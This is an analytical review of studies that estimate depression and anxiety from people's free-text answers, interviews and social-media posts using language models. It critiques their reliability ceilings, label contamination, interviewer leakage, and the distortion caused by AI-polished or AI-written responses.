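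They then registered the finished models, together with a prediction that the correlations would exceed 0.50, and only afterwards tested them on 145 new people from January 2024. Registration stops researchers from trying many versions on the test data and reporting the best one. All the correlations exceeded 0.50, ranging from 0.60 for paragraphs about worry against the worry questionnaire to 0.79 for chosen words about depression against the CES-D. On average they were 0.02 higher than the estimates from the original sample, so the models' accuracy was not limited to the people they were trained on.

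| Format | PHQ-9, original 963 | PHQ-9, new 145 | GAD-7, original 963 | GAD-7, new 145 | Median time for both topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose words | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 61 s |
| Write words | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 134 s |
| Write phrases | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 159 s |
| Write a paragraph | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 243 s |

Selecting words from a list, the format with the least freedom, did best overall. The list came from the words that people in earlier research had used most often for their depression or worry, so picking "lonely" and "tired" from it is not very different from ticking boxes on a form. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 together took a median of 85 seconds. A paragraph takes nearly three times as long to write and reproduces the scales slightly less well, but it gives detail that they lack, such as mental pain. The words "pain" and "painful" tended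 to go with higher scores.

Two weeks later, 122 of the new participants answered everything again. For single formats, model scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 for depression and 0.52 to 0.62 for worry, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the scales. Gu and colleagues suggest that language may reflect real changes that the scales miss. That is possible, but people also describe the same state in different words on different days, which could lower the correlations too. Separating the two effects would require independent evidence of who had changed.

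### Is there a ceiling at 0.78?

Gu and colleagues also combined all eight answers, four about depression and four about worry. Scores from the combined models correlated at 0.78 with the PHQ-9, 0.83 with the CES-D, 0.77 with the GAD-7 and 0.74 with the worry questionnaire. The researchers compared these figures with the scales' own reliabilities, which they put at 0.79, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.80 respectively, and described the models as approaching a theoretical upper limit. The CES-D result is evidence against this interpretation, because 0.83 is higher than the supposed limit of 0.78.

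The real limit follows from classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T, which is the average the person would get over many repetitions, and a random error E that is unrelated to T. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

Now suppose that a model knew everybody's true score. Its output would be T, and the covariance of T with T + E is just Var(T). Its correlation with the questionnaire would therefore be:

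r = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √ρ

If a form has a reliability of 0.78, the highest correlation a model's scores can reach with the form's scores is √0.78, or about 0.88. This ceiling is higher than the reliability because reliability is the correlation expected when the same people fill in the form twice, and both sets of scores contain error. A perfect model's scores contain none, so only the error in the form's scores lowers the correlation.

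The ceiling of 0.78 is probably also too low. Gu and colleagues averaged the two-week retest correlation with the item–total correlation, which measures how closely single items follow the rest of the scale, but a total of 20 items is more reliable than any one of them. The ceiling would be 0.93 using the retest correlation alone (0.87 for the CES-D), or 0.98 using Cronbach's alpha (0.96), which estimates reliability from the agreement among items in one sitting.

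The combined model therefore has more room for improvement than the phrase "upper limit" implies. Its correlation of 0.78 with the PHQ-9 means that it accounts for 61% (0.78²) of the variance in scores. Even by the researchers' own reliability figure, 79% of that variance is repeatable, so the model misses nearly a quarter of what a perfect model could capture.

A real model's scores also contain error, which lowers the ceiling to √(ρ of the model × ρ of the scale). For the chosen words and the CES-D, the retest figures give a ceiling of √(0.69 × 0.87) = 0.77, but the observed correlation in the new sample was 0.79. The small excess may be due to chance. It could also arise if the errors are not independent, because a bad morning can affect both the words people choose and their CES-D answers a few minutes later.

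### What a matching question adds

Errors in the two measures can also overlap because the open question resembles the questionnaire. Gu and colleagues' question used the word "depressed" and covered the same two-week period as the PHQ-9, and participants always answered it before the scales. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that writing about depression may have influenced how people then filled in the scales, which would inflate the correlations.

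Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, call an evaluation a "mirror" when the questions that produce the text correspond directly to the symptoms being scored. In the extreme case, an interviewer asks whether someone has had trouble sleeping and scores the "yes" as 1, and the model is given a transcript containing that "yes". The model is then a second rater of the same answers, so high agreement is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

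Li and colleagues tested how much a model's accuracy depends on overlap between the text it reads and the score it predicts. They interviewed 110 people at a university twice, first about their life history, including work, relationships, health and coping, and then with ten yes-or-no questions about depression. Language models predicted the score of the second interview almost perfectly from its own transcript, and less well from the life history. But both sets of predictions correlated at about 0.54 with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that participants had filled in separately.

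This result is a good reason not to compare a correlation from a mirrored question with one from unrelated text, but it does not prove that the life history is just as informative. A model that copies the interview score can agree with the PHQ-9 only about as well as the interview does, and ten yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure. The life-history interview also asked about sleep, eating and past mental health.

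Li and colleagues count work using Gu and colleagues' data among the mirror studies, although participants in that data wrote their answers and completed the questionnaire separately, and the writing question did not name the nine symptoms. Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, came closer to a mirror study. They turned the first eight PHQ-9 items into open questions, and 704 people answered each in at least 30 words. A small open model, Gemma 2 9B, estimated the questionnaire answers from the text with no training on the task. Its totals correlated at 0.87 with the PHQ-9. The correlation with a different depression scale was nearly as high, at 0.84, so the PHQ-9's exact wording seems to matter less than asking about each symptom in turn.

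Language models can also rate texts in which people were not asked to describe symptoms. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 adults spoke for about one minute a day about the day's most significant event, mostly for two weeks. The recordings averaged 120 words. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated each transcript from 0 to 100 on five broad kinds of problem, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. Every evening the participants also rated themselves on 81 statements.

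People with higher ratings over the whole period also tended to describe themselves as worse off. This between-person correlation averaged 0.42 across the five areas and reached 0.61 for negative affectivity, which includes anxiety and low mood. The ratings also tended to rise on days when a person felt worse than usual, but this within-person correlation was weaker, averaging 0.28 across the five areas and reaching 0.43 for negative affectivity. A minute of talk can therefore help to rank people by their general level of distress, but it is a weak guide to whether a person feels worse on one day than on another.

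Ringwald and colleagues point out that 0.42 is close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier reviews found between people's own ratings of their mental health problems and ratings by people who know them. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the diary and self-rating covered the same day and the statistical analysis filtered day-to-day noise out of each person's average.

### Experts, GPT-4 and the same essays

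In all of these comparisons, a low correlation has two possible causes: the model misread the text, or the text did not contain the answer. Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, can separate them to some extent, because they had people read the same texts. They took the paragraphs about depression by 955 of Gu and colleagues' original participants and prompted GPT-4 to fill in the PHQ-9 on the writer's behalf. The model first had to score the symptoms that the writer clearly stated, quoting the relevant words. It then estimated the remaining symptoms from those and added up the total. Two psychology experts followed the same procedure on a random 209 essays. The correlations for those 209 include:

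| | Experts and GPT-4 | GPT-4 and self-report | Experts and self-report | GPT-5 and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 total | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Low mood | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sleep | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Concentration | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

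The two experts' total scores correlated at 0.83, so GPT-4 agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. This would be a success by the standards of a coding study, but the experts' and GPT-4's scores both matched the writers' self-reports less closely.

A partial correlation shows how much the readers share that the self-reports lack. It is the correlation that remains between two measures after removing what both have in common with a third:

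(0.81 − 0.70 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.68²)) = 0.64

This figure would be near zero if the experts and GPT-4 agreed only because both had recognized the depression that the writers reported. Their agreement also reflects other things, such as a shared impression of how bad the essay sounds and similar habits for filling in what it leaves out. Some of that impression could be right where the questionnaire is wrong, but agreement among readers can't show whether it is. A researcher who had validated GPT-4 only against the experts would have overestimated how well it measures how people say they feel.

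Much of the gap between GPT-4's scores and self-report comes from symptoms the writers left out. Across the 955 essays, GPT-4 found explicit statements for only 26% of the symptom scores it had to give. Its scores correlated with self-report at 0.57 on average for explicit symptoms and 0.39 for those it had to infer. Low mood came up in 96% of essays, as expected from a question about depression, but sleep came up in 11% and appetite in 5%. GPT-4 mostly inferred unmentioned symptoms from low mood and loss of interest.

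Suicidal thoughts are the clearest case. When GPT-4 found an explicit statement about them, its scores correlated with self-report at 0.75, the highest figure for any symptom. But it found such statements in fewer than 6% of essays, about 53 people. In the other essays, the correlation was 0.21. On the questionnaire, 40% of participants reported at least occasional thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, while GPT-4 gave 12% a score above zero. The experts did no better. Most people with such thoughts did not mention them in their essays and had not been asked to.

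GPT-4 made the opposite error with slowed or restless movement, overweighting it as a part of depression. In its scores, this symptom rose and fell with the other symptoms more closely than it did in the self-reports. Such movement is easier for an observer to see than for a writer to describe, and only 3% of essays mentioned it explicitly. A score inferred from the other symptoms will naturally resemble them. Even when essays did mention the movement, agreement with the self-reports was poor (0.33).

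GPT-5 agreed with self-report less than GPT-4 did on all nine symptoms, especially concentration. The difference in agreement on the total score was small, though, and Ganesan and colleagues mark none of these drops as statistically significant. They used the procedure they had designed for GPT-4 with GPT-5. A newer model is not necessarily better at assessing depression, at least with an old prompt.

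### Asking directly, and rating the need for help

In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about suicidal thoughts, which they may not volunteer. Their model estimates a recommendation rather than a diagnosis, on a scale from 1 (no support needed) to 5 (potential crisis). People took a median of less than five minutes to describe their mental health over the past two weeks, any suicidal thoughts and their medical history, and to pick words for their level of depression. The full model's scores correlated at 0.62 with a suicidality scale, compared with 0.46 for a version that used only the general description. Placing the question in front of each answer also improved the model, since a reply such as "no, never" means little by itself.

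Wiebel and colleagues trained the model on 600 people, using ratings by psychology students who had read only the written answers and a few personal details. They tested it on 212 others, whom two or three psychotherapists had rated after seeing everything available over ten weeks: written answers, questionnaires, an interview and clinical history. Using several sources and averaging the experts' ratings avoids relying on a single form or clinician. The model's scores correlated at 0.82 with the averaged ratings and at 0.77 with the PHQ-9.

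The model's ratings correlated with those of two of the psychotherapists at 0.77 and 0.73, slightly below the 0.78 correlation between the two psychotherapists themselves. The researchers note that the model's 0.82 is higher than that 0.78, but the 0.82 is a correlation with an average rating, which is easier to match than one person's rating, as with the majority vote in the Weibo audit.

The reliability ceiling is a problem here too. Wiebel and colleagues describe the psychotherapists' reliability of 0.73 as an upper limit on validity, but the limit is the square root of reliability. They correctly divide by the square root elsewhere, giving 0.82/√0.73 = 0.96, which they call nearly perfect. But 0.73 is the reliability of one psychotherapist. The average of two has a reliability of (2 × 0.73)/(1 + 0.73) = 0.84, and the average of three 0.89. The corrected correlation is then between 0.87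 and 0.89, which is still high but some way from perfect.

It is also unclear how much the model adds to a short questionnaire. The PHQ-9 alone correlated at 0.84 with the psychotherapists' rating, but they had seen the PHQ-9 scores, so this is not a fair comparison. People in Gu and colleagues' sample took a median of 47 seconds to fill in the PHQ-9. Oscar Kjell and Katarina Kjell, who worked on all three of these studies, also co-founded a company that uses language-based assessments for mental health, so tests by independent groups would be especially useful.

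Several of these systems give scores that bunch in the middle, a fault that high correlations can hide. Wiebel and colleagues' model rated people with little need for support too high and people with great need too low. Onysk and Huys found the same pattern with symptom scores. GPT-4 rarely gave the top score. In Ganesan and colleagues' study, for example, 35% of participants reported tiredness "nearly every day", but GPT-4 chose that answer for 0.4%. As a result, people with severe symptoms could fall below a fixed threshold. Wiebel and colleagues show that stretching the model's scores to match the spread of the human ratings removes much of the bias without lowering the correlation.

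### Depression, worry or distress in general?

A model could produce all of these correlations just by measuring how miserable somebody sounds. To test for this, Gu and colleagues compared the models' depression scores with their worry scores. When each score came from the answer to a separate question, such as one paragraph about depression and another about worry, the two correlated at 0.51 to 0.65. The depression and anxiety scales themselves correlated more strongly (0.64 to 0.85), so the models distinguished depression from worry quite well.

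When models estimated depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7) scores from the same answers, the two estimates correlated at between 0.88 and 0.95. Combining all eight answers gave the best agreement with each scale but was among the worst options for telling the scales apart. The estimated scores from that combination correlated at 0.93, while the actual scores correlated at 0.82. Random error in the actual scores accounts for part of this difference. Correcting for it with Cronbach's alpha gives 0.82/√(0.95 × 0.93) = 0.87, which is still below 0.93, so the models made depression and anxiety look more alike than people reported them to be.

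Gu and colleagues also trained models to predict the difference between a person's standardized PHQ-9 (depression) and GAD-7 (anxiety) scores directly. The estimated and actual differences correlated at 0.38 when the models used all eight answers, and at 0.20 or less when they used only one. A clinician who wants to know whether depression or anxiety dominates would do better to ask about each separately, as the researchers recommend.

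The diary study's results were mixed for text without any such question. In each of the five areas, the models' ratings matched the daily self-ratings for that area better than those for the other four. They matched a longer questionnaire from the start of the study less well (an average correlation of 0.28), and in several cases they correlated most strongly with the wrong area. In clinical interviews, the models' ratings of disinhibition (impulsive or reckless behaviour) correlated at 0.32 with the interviewer's rating of disinhibition but at 0.50 with the interviewer's rating of negative affectivity. The participants' own daily ratings had some of the same problems, so the models are not the only cause.

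### Sick leave and visits to the doctor

Events outside the questionnaire are a more independent check, although the studies here rely on people's own reports of them. Gu and colleagues asked about sick leave and healthcare visits for mental health reasons. In the new sample of 145, scores from the paragraphs about depression correlated with these at 0.22 to 0.34. The researchers report that the paragraphs matched or outperformed the corresponding rating scale in 9 of 12 comparisons.

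In six of the nine comparisons where the text did as well as the scales or better, the paragraph about depression was used to estimate the anxiety and worry scales, which are themselves only weakly related to sick leave. If paragraphs about depression are used for the depression scales and paragraphs about worry for the other two, the text does as well or better in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Most of the differences are also far too small to interpret. With 145 people, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.40, and more than half the participants reported no sick leave or visits. The results suggest that the text and the scales were both weakly related to these outcomes, and about equally so.

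Wiebel and colleagues found weaker correlations. Their scores correlated at 0.16 with healthcare visits over three months and at 0.09 with sick days, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Nine in ten of their participants had taken no sick days, which leaves little variation for any measure to explain. A model's scores can therefore agree closely with psychotherapists and questionnaires but be of little use for predicting who takes sick days.

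### Does the text predict who will get worse?

Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, tested whether the tone of people's answers predicts how their depressive symptoms change. They rewrote the nine PHQ-9 items as neutral open questions, for example asking how people had been sleeping instead of asking about trouble sleeping. In two studies, with 179 and 288 people, participants answered these questions and filled in the PHQ-9, then filled it in again three weeks later. Human raters and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored how positive and how negative each answer was, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96.

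Depression does not change much in three weeks, so nearly anything related to the first PHQ-9 score will also be related to the second. The researchers therefore controlled for the first score, age, gender and education. People who had written more negatively still tended to score higher later than their first score alone would suggest. This held in both studies, for the human ratings and for ChatGPT's. Neither sentiment scores from the word-counting program LIWC nor participants' mood during a separate task predicted later depression in this way.

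The effect was small. When the researchers predicted each person's change from a formula fitted to everyone else's data, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.43 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. In the second study, the typical error was 3.23 points on the PHQ-9. Predicting the average change for everybody would have been about as accurate, since the changes had a standard deviation of 3.25 points.

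Measurement error may also explain the result. A single PHQ-9 score contains error, so controlling for it removes only part of a person's current depression. A second measure taken around the same time, such as the tone of their answers, can then improve the forecast by making the estimate of the starting point more accurate. In the second study, human ratings of tone correlated at −0.58 with the first PHQ-9 score and at −0.60 with the later one. Such similar correlations would be expected if nobody's underlying depression had changed. The failure of word counts also fits this explanation, because they were a poorer measure of current depression (−0.47).

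The same doubt applies to an exploratory result from Wiebel and colleagues. Their model helped predict depression, anxiety, stress and suicidality scores ten weeks later, even after accounting for the first score on each scale. For screening, the explanation may not matter much, since a better estimate of someone's current state is useful anyway. To show that language predicts later changes, researchers would need a more reliable baseline, such as the average of several questionnaires from the first few days.

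## What changes when the text is an interview or a social-media post?

Models matched questionnaire scores most closely when people answered direct questions about their mood. An interview transcript also contains the words of the interviewer, who decides what to ask next. Social-media posts are not replies to set questions, and their writers usually haven't filled in a questionnaire, so researchers need another source of labels. The interviewer's words and the substitute labels can each make a model look accurate for reasons that have little to do with the person's mental state.

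Models have detected depression from interviews with fairly high reported accuracy. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that had tested models against questionnaires or clinical diagnoses. Average accuracy was 84% for clinical interviews and 75% for answers to open-ended questions, with 18 studies of each. Both figures are probably somewhat too high because they include only the best model from each study. Accuracy can also be high because most people in a sample are not depressed. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. It was 71% across the 16 studies, of all text types, for which it could be calculated.

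### The interviewer's half of the conversation

Of the 129 results that Fisher and colleagues reviewed, 73 came from DAIC-WOZ or datasets derived from it. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, a hidden operator controls an animated interviewer, Ellie, and chooses her lines from 191 fixed prompts. These include questions about daily life and sleep, expressions of sympathy, and requests such as "could you tell me more?" Each participant's label comes from the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire, rather than a clinician's assessment. A later extension, E-DAIC, adds interviews by a fully automatic Ellie, bringing the total to 275 participants.

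Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, tested whether a model could recognize depressed participants from the interviewer's words alone. They trained one version of each model on the participants' side of the interviews and another on the interviewer's. Besides the two Ellie datasets, they used ANDROIDS, a set of 116 Italian interviews with clinicians' diagnoses. One model was Longformer, a language model for long documents, and the other was a graph network that works mainly from keywords. The scores below are the average of F1 for depressed and non-depressed people:

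| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Keyword model, participant | Keyword model, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

On ANDROIDS, Longformer classified nearly everyone correctly from the interviewers' words alone. The interviewers had instructions to say very little, so this result suggests that they spoke differently to patients and to healthy people. In the Ellie interviews, the keyword model relied mostly on one question about coping and two about whether the participant still goes to therapy and whether it helps. The therapy questions make sense only after the participant has mentioned therapy, so they reveal part of the participant's answers. A model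 that learns from these questions is partly detecting past treatment. It could miss a depressed person who has never sought help and flag someone who has recovered.

The evidence from DAIC-WOZ is weaker. Its development set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, has only 35 interviews, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 amounts to about one interview. On the 47 test interviews, Longformer did clearly better with the participants' words than with the interviewer's, but on the E-DAIC test set it did better with the interviewer's (0.56 against 0.40). The keyword model's score on participants' words fell from 0.85 on the DAIC-WOZ development set to 0.59 on the test set. That drop is bigger than any difference between the speakers, so a high development score on this corpus is weak evidence on its own.

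Researchers can run the same check on any interview model by removing one speaker at a time and comparing the scores on held-out interviews. If the model does nearly as well with the interviewer's words alone as with the full transcript, researchers can't attribute the full score to what the patient said. Watawana and colleagues suggest using only the participant's words, but Wiebel and colleagues' model improved when it could also see the questions. Removing the questions also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the participant's answers to a question about therapy still mention therapy. A prompted model has no labelled interviews to learn such patterns from, but it can still draw conclusions from the questions, so the check is useful there too.

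### Rating interviews in drug trials

Clinical trials reduce the problem by giving every interviewer the same guide. Fodor and colleagues built a system for the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS) that uses interviews of about 40 minutes, with scripted questions and follow-ups for each of the ten symptoms. The team had 1,602 recordings. The interviewing clinicians had scored each one during the conversation, and reviewers had scored it again from the audio. The reviewers' scores were the reference standard.

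GPT-4.1 first sorts the transcript by symptom, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model then scores each part from 0 to 6. On 251 held-out interviews, RoBERTa's totals had a rank correlation of 0.867 with the reviewers' totals and an average error of 3.0 points on a scale from 0 to 60. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to do the scoring instead, its rank correlation was nearly as high (0.849), but its average error was 4.0 points. GPT-4.1 ranked patients better than RoBERTa on most individual symptoms, but not on suicidal thoughts, where the researchers suspect that its safety training made it too cautious.

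The agreement here is between raters of the same conversation, in which the interviewer asked about every symptom on the scale. It is good evidence that a model can apply the scoring rules, but not an independent test of whether the scale measures the patient's depression.

The system also tries to find poor human ratings. A trial can fail to detect a drug's effect if clinicians score inconsistently, so reviewers check their work. They had labelled 610 interviews and judged the clinician's rating to be unreliable in 60 of them. A classifier looks at the differences between the clinician's ten scores and a set of reference scores, then decides whether to flag the interview. On average, each test contained 305 interviews, 30 of them with poor ratings:

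| Source of the reference scores | Poor ratings found (of 30) | Good ratings wrongly flagged (of 275) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 24 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | 8 | 36 |

With RoBERTa's scores, the system flagged 44 interviews, of which 8 had poor ratings. Flagging 44 at random would have found about 4. The reviewers had decided which ratings were poor by comparing the clinicians' scores with their own, so when the classifier used the reviewers' scores, it had the same numbers that the labels came from. Those results look much better, but a simple cut-off on the total difference did just as well. The system still needs a person to score each interview a second time, the work it was supposed to save.

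In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about using models to correct human ratings. Their system, from the company Deliberate Solutions, gives each symptom on the Hamilton depression and anxiety scales its own prompt. The model searches the whole interview for relevant passages, writes a justification and then gives a score. For the interviews with the largest disagreements, a senior rater rescored the recordings without seeing the earlier ratings. Summed over these interviews, the model's totals differed from the senior rater's by 22 points, and the original clinicians' totals differed by 26. The researchers suggest that a model could act as a "corrective layer" for unusual human ratings, but a combined difference of four points is weak evidence for this.

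In the study's main results, from 204 interviews, five models' depression totals correlated with the human ratings at 0.80 to 0.85, so the models ranked people much as the human raters did. But their scores were off by 3.2 to 4.4 points on average. Much of this error was a consistent offset, and the models tended to rate insomnia and anxiety too high. Adding experts' rules for difficult cases, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious outside cause, raised the correlation for the model DeepSeek R1 from 0.80 to 0.88, but its average error grew from 3.4 to 3.7 points. A trial that admits only patients above a certain score would first have to correct the offset, using interviews that people had already rated.

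Ordinary clinical interviews are less focused on depression. *Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 154 German-speaking patients, aged 49 to 89, who had come for dementia screening. The psychologist asked about memory, daily life, sleep, appetite and mood. Without any training on the task, the best open models rated depression with an average error of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.11 for dementia. How good 0.60 is depends on how much the patients' scores varied, because if most patients had mild symptoms, guessing the average for everyone would also come close.

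### What a forum label records

Without questionnaires, social media researchers rely on proxy labels, such as membership of a depression forum, a statement like "I was diagnosed", or certain keywords. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) warns that keywords ignore context and that automatic sentiment labels can confuse sadness with clinical depression. If people label the posts by reading them, the same text both defines the condition and predicts it. Fisher and colleagues left out studies based only on social media partly because this happens often.

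Forum members are also not a random sample of people with depression. They have recognized a problem, decided to discuss it and found the energy to write. Depression can change how much people post, so the sample may miss those who have withdrawn from social media. The comparison group may include people who have depression but never mention it online.

Suppose a study labels 1,000 members of a depression forum as depressed and 1,000 other users as not depressed. In fact, only 700 of the forum members are currently depressed, while the rest have recovered or are asking on behalf of a relative, and 100 of the other users are depressed. A perfect detector of depression would flag 800 people, but under the study's labels it would have missed 300 forum members and raised 100 false alarms, so its accuracy would be only 80%. A model that had learned only the forum's vocabulary, such as the names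 of antidepressants, could score 100%.

A model can match the label most easily by relying on topic words, such as the names of conditions and drugs. Removing those names gives a rough test of how much the model depends on topic words. Testing it on the same people's posts about other subjects is better, but neither test can show which of those people were really depressed.

### When an older classifier wins

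In *Comparing traditional natural language processing and large language models*, Kallstenius, Capusan and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on 52,681 posts sorted into seven categories: normal, depression, suicidal, anxiety, stress, bipolar disorder and personality disorder. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, used the frequencies of single words and word pairs and classified 95% of posts correctly. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini got 91% right, and the same model with only a prompt got 65%. The researchers conclude that prompted general models are inadequate for this work.

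The labels do not support such a broad conclusion. The posts came from several older collections, including one of depression posts on Reddit and one of suicidal tweets, so a label can coincide with a platform, a topic or a way of cleaning the text. The two trained methods could learn these patterns from tens of thousands of examples, but the prompted model had no chance to. Kallstenius and colleagues point out that the labels are not clinical diagnoses.

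The categories also overlap, since a post can express both depression and suicidal thoughts, but the dataset allows only one label. The prompted model labelled 32% of the "depression" posts as "suicidal", and even the fine-tuned model labelled 20% of the "suicidal" posts as "depression".

Some of the classifier's success may also come from overlap between its training and test data. The dataset does not record who wrote each post, so both sets could include posts by the same person. The researchers also created extra examples by translating posts into French and back, and they describe this step before the split into training and test sets. If they did it in that order, the training data contained near-copies of some test posts, which would be very easy to recognize from word frequencies.

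The study shows that a short prompt reproduces an existing dataset's labels poorly, at least with a small model from 2024. To find out which method best recognizes depression, researchers would have to test all three on people whose condition they had established separately.

### Posts with better labels

Researchers inferred depression from Facebook posts before today's language models existed. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) predicted users' scores on depression questions with a correlation of about 0.39. Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) predicted depression diagnoses in medical records with an AUC of 0.72. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

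Zhang and colleagues pooled 15 models from 11 more recent studies, all of which used either the PHQ-9 or a clinician's diagnosis as the label. The average correlation was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.69). The average was 0.69 for clinicians' diagnoses and 0.50 for the PHQ-9.

The reviewers calculated these correlations from each model's sensitivity and specificity, not directly from severity scores, so comparing them with the Facebook results requires a conversion. With groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, nearly the same as the result from the Facebook questionnaires. By a similar conversion, the newer average of 0.61 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each. The figures are about 85% for clinicians' diagnoses and 74% for the PHQ-9.

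The newer models appear considerably better, but they were also tested on different texts. Besides posts, Zhang and colleagues included interviews, writing tasks and diaries, which people often produce in response to questions about how they are. Their review also took the best model for each dataset and excluded older papers with few citations, both of which favor better results. The advantage of clinicians' labels may reflect a better standard, but these studies may also have compared clear cases with healthy people, who are easier to tell apart than people just above and below a PHQ-9 threshold. Since Fisher and colleagues excluded studies based only on posts, neither review gives a recent figure directly comparable with the Facebook results.

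Other recent projects improve the labelling of the text but do not measure the writer's condition. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), psychologists and other mental health professionals marked the passages in posts that expressed depressive symptoms. Their labels should be better than labels based on a forum's name, but the professionals saw only the posts. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a severity index that combines eight emotions and is partly inspired by the PHQ-9. The researchers applied it to 469,692 Reddit posts. Such an index can track how much distress people express in a forum, but it does not provide PHQ-9 scores for the people who posted.

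### Text that an AI has polished

All these methods assume that the words are the writer's own. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines how LLM use changes writing, using seven datasets with over 880,000 texts. In Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, writing complexity varied less from text to text after ChatGPT's release. Other changes over the same years could have contributed to this, so the researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The rewriting typically reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, although one combination of model and prompt increased it for the abstracts.

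The team then tested whether classifiers could still infer traits such as personality, empathy and age group from rewritten texts. Average F1 fell by about six points, which matters because the classifiers had not been far above chance. For empathy, F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.60, while random guessing would give 0.54, so rewriting removed almost half of the advantage over guessing. Rewriting also made the writers seem older and less empathic. The team did not test depression, and a passing mood may survive rewriting better or worse than a lasting trait does.

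In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four small open models to polish messages before sending, including essays in which people reacted to distressing news. A classifier's estimates of the writers' distress correlated at 0.58 with the reference ratings for the original essays. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.59 after polishing by any of the three Qwen models, but it fell to 0.50 with Llama 3.1, and retraining the classifier on polished text did not help. Polishing weakened signs of hostility much more, because Llama removed swearing and repeated punctuation.

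Llama's polishing also made the essays read as more distressed, by 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest writers and 0.27 for the most distressed. The ranking of writers stayed mostly intact, but their scores moved up and closer together. In a survey, this could push calm people who use a writing assistant over a fixed threshold. It could also create a false difference between groups that use such assistants at different rates. The size of the effect may not carry over to depression, because these essays expressed distress about a news story.

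It is less clear whether polishing preserves what people say. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original, which they take to mean that the core content survived. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of texts even when told to correct only the grammar. Both results can be true, because a text can stay very similar overall and still change in a small way that matters. If an assistant turns "I'm awake until three most nights" into "I often struggle to fall asleep", the topic is the same, but the PHQ-9 score for sleep could fall from 2 to 1.

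### Answers that the respondent did not write

Survey respondents can also have a chatbot write the whole answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasted text in a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when people copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is based on four of 50 people, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. None of the Prolific respondents admitted using AI.

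These rates may differ in a mental health survey, where some people want to describe their experience and others would rather not. In Gu and colleagues' research, answers from January 2024, over a year after ChatGPT's release, matched the questionnaires as closely as answers from 2020 did, so AI-written answers probably had little effect on that sample.

Xu and Malkin compared answers to one of the open questions. The answers from suspected AI users had a median of 31 words, against 12 for the rest. They also covered more themes (four against one) and were more alike. In a survey on depression, a chatbot asked for a complete answer could add common symptoms that the respondent does not have, and a model that scores each symptom would count them.

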